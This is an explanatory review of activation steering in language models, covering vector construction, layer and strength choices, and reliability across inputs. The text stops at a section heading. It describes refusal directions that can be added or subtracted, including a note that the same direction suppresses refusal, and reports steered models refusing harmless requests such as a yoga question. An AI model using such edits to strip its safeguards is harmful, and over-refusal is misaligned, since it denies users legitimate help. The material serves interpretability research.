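# Activation steering of language models during decoding, and its sensitivity to layer and strength

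## Hidden states, decoding steps and the edit itself

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it writes. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Steering alters some of these lists, usually by repeatedly adding one fixed list of numbers to them, and otherwise lets the computation run as usual. The aim might be a kinder film review, a more truthful answer, or a chat assistant that stops refusing harmless questions.

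Fine-tuning and prompting are more familiar ways to get such changes. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which alters its weights, the billions of fixed numbers that define it. Prompting alters only the input text. Steering changes neither, and switching off the edit restores the original model. Steering requires access to the model's internals, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it is a tool for people who run the model themselves. How well it works depends heavily on a few settings, above all where in the model the edit is made and how large it is.

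### One token's way through the model

Nearly all steering research concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind current chat models, in which each piece of text can draw only on what came before it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows a word through such a model. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might be number 1777. A lookup table called the embedding matrix then turns the number into a vector. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the openly released Meta model that Braun steers, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, which change its contents but not its size. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

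Each layer updates the hidden state h in two moves, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out in essentially this form:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state. The match between the current token's query and the keys of the tokens up to that point determines how much each value contributes to the current token's hidden state. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before attention or the feed-forward network uses it. As a result, a layer's computation depends mostly on the hidden state's direction and much less on its length.

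The plus signs matter most for steering, because each layer adds to h instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. A vector that a person adds from outside enters the sum just as a layer's output does, and is carried to the later layers.

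After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Raising one token's logit by 1 therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, but raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 148, so a modest change in the size of an edit can turn a slight preference into near certainty. A sampling rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The model takes that token as input and computes the next one. Each pass that produces a new token is called a decoding step.

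The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a separate cache for each layer. At each decoding step, the model processes only the newest token, adds its key and value to the cache, and attends to all the cached keys and values, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes.

Experimenters have to choose between base models and instruction-tuned or chat models, which can share the same architecture. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token of text, using two trillion tokens in the case of Llama 2. An instruction-tuned or chat model has been trained further, first on example answers and then usually on human preferences between answers, so that it responds to requests and declines some of them. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needed both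 kinds. It studied refusal in chat models, because a model that never refuses has no refusal behavior to steer. It studied toxicity in base models, so that trained refusals could not affect the results.

### Adding a vector, removing a component

The most common edit is one line long:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed vector with as many entries as the hidden state, and α is the strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α pushes it towards gloom instead of cheer. The edit also requires a choice of layer and of the tokens whose hidden states will be changed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that most earlier work edits the residual stream, usually at the output of a chosen layer. Braun, for instance, adds the vector to the output of layer 13. In code, a small function takes the hidden state from one layer, edits it and passes it to the next, without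 changing the model's weights.

From that layer on, the edit affects the output both directly and through the later layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as the unembedding of Norm(h + αv + R(α)). The term αv is the edit itself, which the residual additions carry forward unchanged to the final normalization. R(α) is everything the later layers add, which also changes because their input has changed. This change is hard to predict, and it is one reason the same vector can have such different effects at different depths.

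An edit can also affect later tokens through the cache. Keys and values are linear projections of hidden states, written k = W_K h and v = W_V h in *InfoFlow KV* (2026) (here v is a value, not a steering vector). Editing a token's hidden state at layer 13 therefore changes that token's keys and values in the layers above 13. These altered keys and values are cached, and every later token can attend to them. Finally, the edit can act through the text, because a token that the model would not have chosen without the edit becomes part of the input for all that follows. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points to both of these lasting effects, through which an edit to a single token can keep shaping the output after the editing has stopped.

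Many people apply the edit at every decoding step, which makes it a continuous intervention rather than one that changes only a few tokens. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) writes the edit with a time index, h(t) ← h(t) + αv at each generation step t, and Braun also applies it at every step. The distinction is easy to miss because the formula looks the same either way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector to every token of the prompt, and mention editing only the prompt's last token as an alternative. Two experiments with α = 2 may therefore differ enormously in how much they have added to the computation by the end of a long answer.

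The other basic edit takes something out. Let s be a direction of length one. The dot product h·s, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing, measures how far h extends along s. Removal subtracts exactly that much:

h ← h − (h·s)s

Bartoszcze and colleagues give the version for a vector v of any length, h − (h·v / |v|²)v, which divides by the squared length. Without this division, the edit removes too much or too little unless v has length 1.

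A hidden state with two entries shows how the edits differ. With h = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), adding s with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and adding it again gives (7, 4). Removing the component along s gives (0, 4), and a second removal changes nothing. If h is instead (−1, 4), which leans slightly against the concept, addition gives (1, 4) and removal gives (0, 4). Removal raises a negative component to zero, so it erases opposition to a concept as well as the concept itself. It is convenient because it has no strength to tune, but it can only bring a component to zero, and a later layer can write the component back.

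Both edits are cases of a more general one that Karlekar and colleagues set out. Measure the current coefficient c of the hidden state along s, decide on a coefficient c′ that you would prefer, and add the difference:

h ← h + (c′ − c)s

Removal sets c′ to zero. Setting c′ to a value measured on another example transplants that example's degree of the concept. Adding a fixed vector is the same as always choosing c′ a constant distance from c. Their version measures c from a baseline vector b, which is the same for all inputs, rather than from zero. Removal then leaves the hidden state with the baseline's component along s, whereas the plain formula leaves it with none. These edits are quite different if a layer's hidden states all sit well to one side of zero.

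### The assumption behind both edits

Neither formula would be of much use unless a concept such as cheerfulness or refusal corresponded to a direction in the space of hidden states. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many do. Karlekar and colleagues state it as an equation, in which a hidden state is a baseline plus a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular unit directions,

h = b + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … ,

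where each weight says how strongly the corresponding concept is present. The idea goes back to word vectors, the embeddings of single words that researchers studied before transformers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

Braun distinguishes several properties that people conflate under one name, and each matters to steering in a different way. An adjustable α makes sense only if the concept grows steadily stronger as the hidden state moves along the direction. Using one vector for every prompt requires the direction to be the same in every context. Leaving other concepts unchanged requires their directions to be perpendicular to it. This was already a problem with word vectors, where "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" came out near "homemaker". Removing a concept also requires that it have no second direction along which it survives, and Karlekar and colleagues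 acknowledge that a concept may well have more than one direction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. A cruder division into weak and strong versions is more useful for steering. The weak version is that some concepts have approximately linear directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all do. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for the weak version and call the hypothesis as a whole unproven. Braun cites experimental counter-evidence and considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak version is enough to make steering worth trying, but it does not guarantee that any given concept has such a direction, so accepting it does not justify a particular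 edit without checking the concept involved.

### From gradients to fixed vectors

The early method for controlling a language model through its internal state, with its weights fixed, took much more work than adding a vector. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, and attached a small attribute model that scored text for a topic or sentiment. The attribute model was either a list of words or a classifier with a single trained layer. At every decoding step, the method computed the gradient of this score and moved the cached keys and values in the direction that raised it fastest, typically 3 to 10 times before the model chose a token. With the strength set to zero, the model behaved as it originally did.

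Even this method, which recalculated its update from the current text at every step, had trouble staying fluent. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unrestrained updates soon produce improbable nonsense that satisfies the classifier. To prevent this, they penalized straying from the unmodified model's predictions and blended the altered and unaltered probabilities before sampling each token.

Subramani and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent could also find a single vector which, added to a frozen model's hidden states, made it produce a chosen sentence almost perfectly, though each new vector needed its own search. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropped the search and obtained a usable vector by subtraction. With that, the cost of steering nearly vanished. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability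 and Control for Large Language Models*, apply h + αv during ordinary cached decoding, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, without any additional passes. (They add it to the output of the attention operation inside a layer, one of several variations on the usual place.)

The gradient method computed its edit afresh at each step, whereas the user of a fixed vector has to specify the edit in advance. Zhu and Zhu list the choices as direction, strength, layer and token position. A poor choice of any of them can ruin the result, but the failure is easiest to see with strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that the intended behaviour does not appear if α is too small, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too large. Braun offers a plausible explanation. The edit has to outweigh the model's existing tendencies, but it must not move the hidden state so far from those seen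 in training that the later layers cannot process it properly. The range between those limits may be narrow, and Braun suspects that the strength needed varies from one prompt to the next, in which case no single α would suit them all. Desai and colleagues, who also warn that excessive strength can make the text degenerate, cap the size of the edit and scale it separately for each layer.

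## Building a direction for sentiment, truthfulness or refusal

The direction has to be chosen first, because layer, strength and token position only matter once there is a vector to add. Nearly every method of finding one starts by contrasting text that shows the behaviour with text that does not. Researchers disagree about what to contrast, and about whether to get the vector by subtraction or by training. These choices affect the result because a vector captures whatever separates the two sets of text, which may not be quite the behaviour it is named after.

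### Sentiment from two words

Turner and colleagues built a steering direction from a single pair of opposing prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They called the method activation addition and demonstrated it on GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They recorded the hidden states entering layer 6 for each prompt and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They then ran the model on an ordinary prompt and added five times this difference at layer 6. When given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with insults and the steered model with compliments.

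GPT-2-XL's software puts the same marker at the start of every text, so both prompts have identical hidden states at that position and the difference is zero. The tokenizer splits "Hate" into two tokens but keeps "Love" whole, so Turner and colleagues pad "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. The edit therefore directly changes the hidden states of only two words in "I hate you because", the "I" and the "hate", and affects the rest of the text through attention.

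Subtracting the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love" is essential. With a blank prompt in place of "Hate", at layer 10 and a coefficient of 3, the model still called the reader a jerk. A plausible reason is that the hidden state for "Love" also encodes much that is unrelated to love, such as the fact that the text is a single capitalised word. Subtracting the state for "Hate" removes whatever the two have in common.

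Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector merely inserts a word, as if someone had typed it into the prompt, using an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20. They replaced it with the difference between the two words' embeddings, taken before any layer had processed them. Adding this difference at layer 20 made the text barely angrier, if at all. A difference recorded just before layer 2 had a stronger but erratic effect, and the one recorded at layer 20 had the strongest. So the layers below the edit are largely responsible for turning a word into a usable direction.

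The sample completions are weak evidence because the team tried various prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of the first three outputs. A later revision of the paper includes a more rigorous test, in which models had to continue 1,000 IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment and a separate classifier judged the results. Steering with "Love" minus "Hate" raised the share of negative reviews that turned positive from 44.5% without steering to 56.4% in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from 41.7% to 66.9% in Llama 3 8B. Steering in the other direction raised the share of positive reviews that turned negative from 17.5% to 43.2% in OPT and from 13.8% to 26.8% in Llama 3. The text also became less natural. Steering towards positive sentiment more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another model, in both models.

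Activation addition needs only one run of the model on each of two short prompts, with no labelled data and no training. Most of the work is finding a good pair of prompts by trial and error, and then a layer and a coefficient to go with it. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, although they found that good settings for one vector often worked for others.

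### A difference of means by hand

A vector made from one pair of texts reflects every incidental difference between them. The usual remedy is to use many examples and take the difference of means, which is the average hidden state on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and a model read three cheerful sentences and three gloomy ones on matching subjects.

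| Pair | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (7, 1) | (3, 3) | (4, −2) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Mean | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (5, 3) − (2, 2) = (3, 1). Averaging the three differences gives the same answer, so the examples don't strictly have to come in pairs. Pair 2 alone would have given (4, −2), and pair 3 alone (2, 4). These two vectors are perpendicular, since 4 × 2 + (−2) × 4 = 0, though each is a reasonable estimate of "cheerful minus gloomy" from one pair of sentences.

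The vector's natural length is the distance between the two means, √10 or about 3.2. Adding the vector with strength 1 moves the average gloomy state exactly onto the average cheerful one. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the strength must be multiplied by about 3.2 to get the same edit, which is one reason strengths from different papers are hard to compare.

Averaging cannot remove a difference that all the pairs share. Suppose every cheerful sentence ended in an exclamation mark, which adds 2 to the second entry. The vector would become (3, 3), which points 45 degrees above the first axis instead of 18, and a thousand more such examples would not correct it. If half of the sentences in each group ended that way, the exclamation marks would raise both means equally and their effect would cancel. So the design of the contrast usually deserves more attention than the number of examples.

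### Truthfulness from 48 attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones by reading the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The classifier's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own written answers. If the activations already separate truth from falsehood, pushing them towards the true side might improve the answers.

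Li and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. "Truthfulness" here means avoiding popular errors, which they stress is only one sense of the word.

They worked inside the attention operation, before its output joins the residual stream. Attention consists of several parallel parts called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. For every head, the team trained a probe, a linear classifier of the form

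p = sigmoid(θ · x),

where x is the head's output at the last token of the answer, θ is a list of learned weights, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is true. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Many heads did no better than a coin toss. The best one, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. The team kept the 48 heads with the highest accuracy and left the others alone.

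Each chosen head then needs a direction. The difference of means worked better than the probe's weights, even though the weights define the direction that best separates true from false. Li and colleagues compared the two on a score that counts answers as good only if they are both true and informative. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unsteered, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. A good direction for detecting a property is evidently not always a good one to steer along. A probe can rely on any small but dependable difference between the groups, and moving the activations along that difference may do little.

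During generation, the output of each chosen head changes at every new token:

x ← x + ασθ

Here θ is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Multiplying by σ scales the push to each head's normal spread. The team chose α = 15, which moves each selected head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, but the method edits fewer than 5% of heads. Editing every head worked less well, even with a strength tuned for that case. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix on its way to the residual stream, so the intervention amounts to adding one constant vector per affected layer, as in the simpler edit h + αv. Storing these vectors in the model's bias terms makes the change permanent.

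With directions built from just 5% of the questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. A model could score 100% on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so the benchmark's main measure is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share. That product rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, which implies that the informative share fell from about 97% to 89%. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, the truthful share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 32.5% to 65.1% for the instruction-tuned model Alpaca, is also this product, although the abstract describes it as truthfulness.

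Raising α further makes the model answer "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rises and then falls. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or more about getting an answer. Some of the gain may also come from caution. In the 5% experiment, the written answers improved far more than accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank a true answer above the false ones. That accuracy barely changed (25.7% to 25.9%).

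The method is more complex than activation addition because it requires a probe for every head and adds the number of heads to steer as a setting to tune. It still needs little data. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 examples can locate the heads and directions, and that truthfulness stops improving early as the training set grows. They also found that a second probe on the same head, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still performed better than chance, so truthfulness is not confined to one direction even within a single head.

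### Refusal from answer letters

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) kept activation addition simple but used hundreds of pairs. (The published version names the first author as Nina Rimsky, so the paper is often cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues.) Their refusal set contains 408 questions that a chat model is not supposed to answer directly, such as how to plagiarise an essay without getting caught. Each question has two options, labelled A and B, one that answers and one that declines.

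The researchers run the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the option that declines and once by the letter of the option that complies. They record the hidden state at the letter in both runs and average the difference over all the questions. The two texts differ in only one token, so subject and wording cancel, leaving the difference between having just declined and having just complied. The average also includes any difference between the letters themselves, unless A and B each stand for refusal about equally often.

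The researchers added the refusal vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with strength 1, to every token after the user's prompt. On 50 new multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the refusing option rose from 0.74 to 0.89. Making a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Unlike fine-tuning, it required no backward passes, which calculate how to change each weight during training.

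At this strength, the refusal vector changed which of two printed options the model preferred but had almost no effect on the answers it wrote itself. GPT-4 rated those written answers for refusal from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.62 both with and without steering. The test could detect a steering effect, since a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70 under the same conditions.

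In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat a question about secretly keeping a buried fortune and appended the letter of the greedy option, as if the model had chosen it. They also added a wealth-seeking vector made with the method of Panickssery and colleagues. The model still advised against claiming the wealth and recommended honesty. Because the model did not act on the choice that the letter stood for, a vector built from hidden states at such letters may represent the letter better than the behaviour.

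Panickssery and colleagues had checked for this and found that the model usually went on to justify whichever option they supplied. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The two findings are compatible, since a chat model's training discourages theft much more firmly than sycophancy. If that explains the difference, the method should work best where the model will justify either option. Refusal is a harder case, because a safety-trained model is likely to reject the option that complies.

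The procedure is nevertheless still used. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied it to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, with a separate refusal vector for each layer.

### Refusal from harmful and harmless requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) contrasted requests instead of answers. They used 128 harmful instructions, which chat models normally refuse, and 128 harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets.

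The researchers recorded the hidden states at the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's request and the reply, when the model has read the whole request but written nothing. Llama 3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on 64 further instructions and kept one per model. Among other conditions, the chosen vector had to cause refusals when added to the hidden states on harmless requests, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. The last layers were excluded because their vectors might only raise the probability of an opening word like "I", as in "I cannot", without representing anything more general. For the largest models, the selection took about an hour.

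Adding the chosen vector to every token, with strength 1 and at the layer it came from, made the models refuse even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The same direction can also suppress refusal.

Adding the vector at strength 1 moves the average harmless request to where the average harmful one lies, but the effect varied widely between models. As a quick measure of refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed the odds that a reply to a harmless request would begin with a token typical of refusals. With the vector added, the average score corresponds to odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in Llama 3 8B, about 3 to 1 in Qwen 7B, and barely better than even in Llama 3 70B. The method therefore produces a direction that works in all of these models, but the vector's original length does not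 predict the strength needed.

The refusal vector may represent more than refusal, because the two sets of instructions differ in whether they are harmful as well as in whether the model refuses them. Gemma's excuse about yoga suggests that the vector also carried some notion of danger. The letter-based contrast avoids this problem by using the same question on both sides, but it has the weakness that Cao and colleagues found. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sorted examples by whether the model refused and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so the paper built one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over the whole written reasoning.

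A model can have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinctly different. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for cases in which the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering with any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing what it should not. The choice of direction may therefore matter little to someone who only wants more refusals, but someone who wants a particular kind of refusal has more reason to choose contrasting examples that match it.

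### Contrasts that a language model writes

Collecting hundreds of examples for every new behaviour is tedious, so since 2025 researchers have increasingly left it to language models. The best-known procedure comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which built directions for traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. A person supplies only the trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and 40 questions that could elicit the trait. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and half to test it.

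The model to be steered answers the first 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't follow the instruction. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then take the difference between the means of the two groups.

This addresses the weakness of answer letters, because the hidden states come from text that the model wrote itself and that the judge has confirmed shows the behaviour. If the model refuses to play a greedy character, that answer is left out of the greedy average. The filter also reveals when the instructions fail to produce a trait, because few answers will pass. However, the method has to generate and grade many complete answers, whereas Panickssery and colleagues only had to record two hidden states per question, one for each letter.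 It may also introduce a confound, because the model can still attend to the instruction while it writes, so the vector might partly encode being told to flatter as well as flattery. Testing the vector on new questions without any such instruction, as Chen and colleagues did, shows whether it has an effect of its own.

Automation makes the contrasts easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what they should isolate. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which also constructs contrast sets automatically, gives examples of a refusal vector that is too general. The vector, made by contrastive activation addition, led a model to refuse to tell a bedtime story about a friendly dragon, on the grounds that fire-breathing creatures might not suit young readers. It also led the model to refuse to help debug one harmless line of Python. The paper's own steering method left both answers unchanged. These cases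 are hand-picked, but they show that a vector meant to make a model refuse harmful requests may instead represent refusal in general and block harmless requests too.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

It is also possible to collect directions first and look for a use afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

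h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

For each hidden state, nearly all the weights f are zero. This decomposition has the same form as the equation for the linear representation hypothesis, except that the directions d are learned in training instead of coming from a list of chosen concepts. There are usually tens of thousands of these directions, which are called features. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the passages in which its weight is large. To steer, one picks a feature with a suitable label and adds its d to the hidden state. Anthropic made the technique famous in 2024 with a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

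Once the autoencoder is trained, finding a new direction requires only a search through the feature labels, with no need to write contrasting examples. A feature may also represent something that nobody would have thought to write such examples for. But training an autoencoder takes a very large number of hidden states and has to be repeated for each layer of interest, so in practice people rely on published ones, such as those Google released for its Gemma models.

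The main weakness of autoencoder features is their labels, which describe the text in which a feature is active but don't establish what the model will write when someone adds the feature. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from a benchmark called AxBench, in which autoencoder features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, below the difference of means in all four comparisons. They scored this low even though the benchmark's concepts came from the labels of autoencoder features.

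Features may be more useful for decomposing an existing direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used them to explain why its 11 directions steered so similarly despite differing so much. The directions shared a core set of refusal features, and each category added others that shaped the style of the refusal. A difference of means blends all of these features into one vector, and they can't be identified from the vector alone.

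### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All the vectors so far come from observing the model, and they assume that whatever accompanies a behaviour also causes it. Training a vector directly avoids this assumption. Training starts with a vector of zeros, adds it to the hidden states, and repeatedly adjusts it to make the desired text more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Early methods of this kind found a separate vector for each sentence, but newer ones learn a single vector for a behaviour from many examples.

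Cao and colleagues train on questions that each have two complete answers, r_T showing the target behaviour and r_O its opposite. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization or BiPO, minimises

−log σ( dβ [ log p_dv(r_T)/p(r_T) − log p_dv(r_O)/p(r_O) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, not the standard deviation above. The term p is the probability under the unsteered model, and p_dv is the probability under the model with d times the vector v added. The factor β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. At each training step, d is randomly set to 1 or −1. When d is 1, training adjusts v so that adding it makes the target answer more probable and the opposite answer less probable. When d is −1, training adjusts v so that subtracting it has the reverse effect.

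The vector v starts at zero, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose that after some training, adding v makes the target answer e² (about 7.4) times as probable and the opposite answer 1/e (about 0.37) times as probable. The bracket is then 2 − (−1) = 3. With d = 1 and β = 0.1, the logistic function gives σ(0.3), or about 0.57, and further training raises this value.

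They trained such vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and GPT-4 rated the model's free-form answers from 1 to 4. Adding the vector for power-seeking raised the average from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.37 to 2.64. On TruthfulQA, the trained vector clearly improved truthfulness, whereas vectors from contrastive activation addition hardly affected it. These results are consistent with the criticism of answer letters, since the training objective uses whole answers instead of letters.

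Wu and colleagues set a harder task, which was to work an arbitrary concept, such as apple trees, into replies to unrelated instructions. BiPO did badly at it, scoring about 0.2 out of 2. They suspect that the comparison with the original model is to blame. The formula rewards relative changes in probability and keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one, but an answer about programming that mentions apple trees is one that the unsteered model would almost never write. Their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering or RePS, drops the comparison. In its place, it maximises a difference between two log-probabilities, both from the steered model:

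Δ = (b/n_c) log p_v(y_c) − (1/n) log p_v(y)

The answer y_c contains the concept, and y is the ordinary answer. Dividing by their lengths in tokens, n_c and n, keeps longer answers from counting more. The factor b is at least 1 and grows with how much more probable the ordinary answer is than the concept answer under the unsteered model. The least likely concept answers therefore get the most weight, whereas BiPO would hold the model back on them. A second term trains the model to favor the ordinary answer when any positive component along the vector is removed from the hidden states, so that the concept depends on this one direction.

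During training, Wu and colleagues also multiply the vector by randomly chosen strengths. Earlier methods trained a vector at one strength and then let users adjust the strength, assuming the effect would scale. Varying the strength during training prepares the vector for that use, and they report that it made training considerably more stable. In two sizes of Gemma 2, vectors trained this way scored between 0.61 and 0.89, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for the difference of means.

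Each concept needed only 72 pairs of answers, fewer than Panickssery and colleagues used for refusal, and a language model wrote the answers containing the concept. Computation is a bigger burden than data, because training sends gradients back through every layer above the edit, which takes much more memory than running the model. Training also adds settings to tune, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Wu and colleagues made 72 trial runs to tune each combination of objective and method on the smaller Gemma models, and 168 on the larger ones. For a behaviour that a chat model already shows readily, such as refusal, Arditi and colleagues got an effective direction from 256 short prompts without any training. Training is easier to justify for text that the model would hardly ever produce unprompted.

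## Testing whether a direction works on other inputs and models

A vector that strengthens a behaviour on average can still weaken it on many individual inputs. Most published results are averages, such as a mean refusal probability or a share of truthful answers, so they don't show how often this happens. Anyone who relies on a steered model needs to know that, and also whether a method that worked on one model will work on another.

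### How one vector can push two inputs in opposite directions

Suppose a model has to answer "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" shows the behaviour. Let m be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". For a small edit, adding αv to the hidden state changes m by approximately

Δm ≈ α(g · v)

where g is the gradient of m, which lists how fast m rises with each entry of the hidden state. The vector v is the same for every input, but g is not, because the later layers also respond to the rest of the prompt. Take v = (3, 1), the vector from the cheerful and gloomy sentences, and three inputs whose gradients are (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1). At strength 1 the effects are 3, 2.5 and −2. The average is about 1.2, which looks like success, but the third input has moved away from the behaviour. Doubling α doubles all three effects, so within this approximation more strength only makes the third input worse.

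Under the formula, reversing v reverses the sign of every effect, so if v moves an input the right way, −v moves it the wrong way. A random direction is as likely to be −v as v, so on average it moves half of the inputs the wrong way. A steering vector that also moves half of the inputs the wrong way is no better than chance at getting the sign right, even if its mean effect is positive.

### Variation across inputs

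Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition, the method that Panickssery and colleagues used for refusal, to 40 datasets. Most came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a large collection of model-generated questions about a model's personality and attitudes. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting logit differences. They measure steerability by the slope of this line. If the slope for an input is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and they call the input anti-steerable.

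Every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs. In several datasets they made up almost half of the inputs, which is about what a random direction would produce. In the worst datasets, the slopes often fell into two clusters instead of scattering around one value, so the vector seemed to have different effects on two kinds of question.

The answer format partly explained the variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B, and likewise "Yes" and "No", between the two kinds of answer, but the models were still easier to steer when a particular letter or word stood for the behaviour. That letter was B in a dataset on accepting correction and A in one on self-awareness. This bias accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

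*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering had a standardised effect of 4.94, relative to random vectors of the same length, with the original answer labels and almost exactly zero with the labels reversed. After the reversal, the effect should have stayed similar if the vectors represented only the meaning of the answers, or changed sign if they represented only the labels. An average of zero would be expected if the two influences cancelled out.

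Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well with the original prompts. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, steering was somewhat weaker with the changed prompts. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

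### What the training examples can predict

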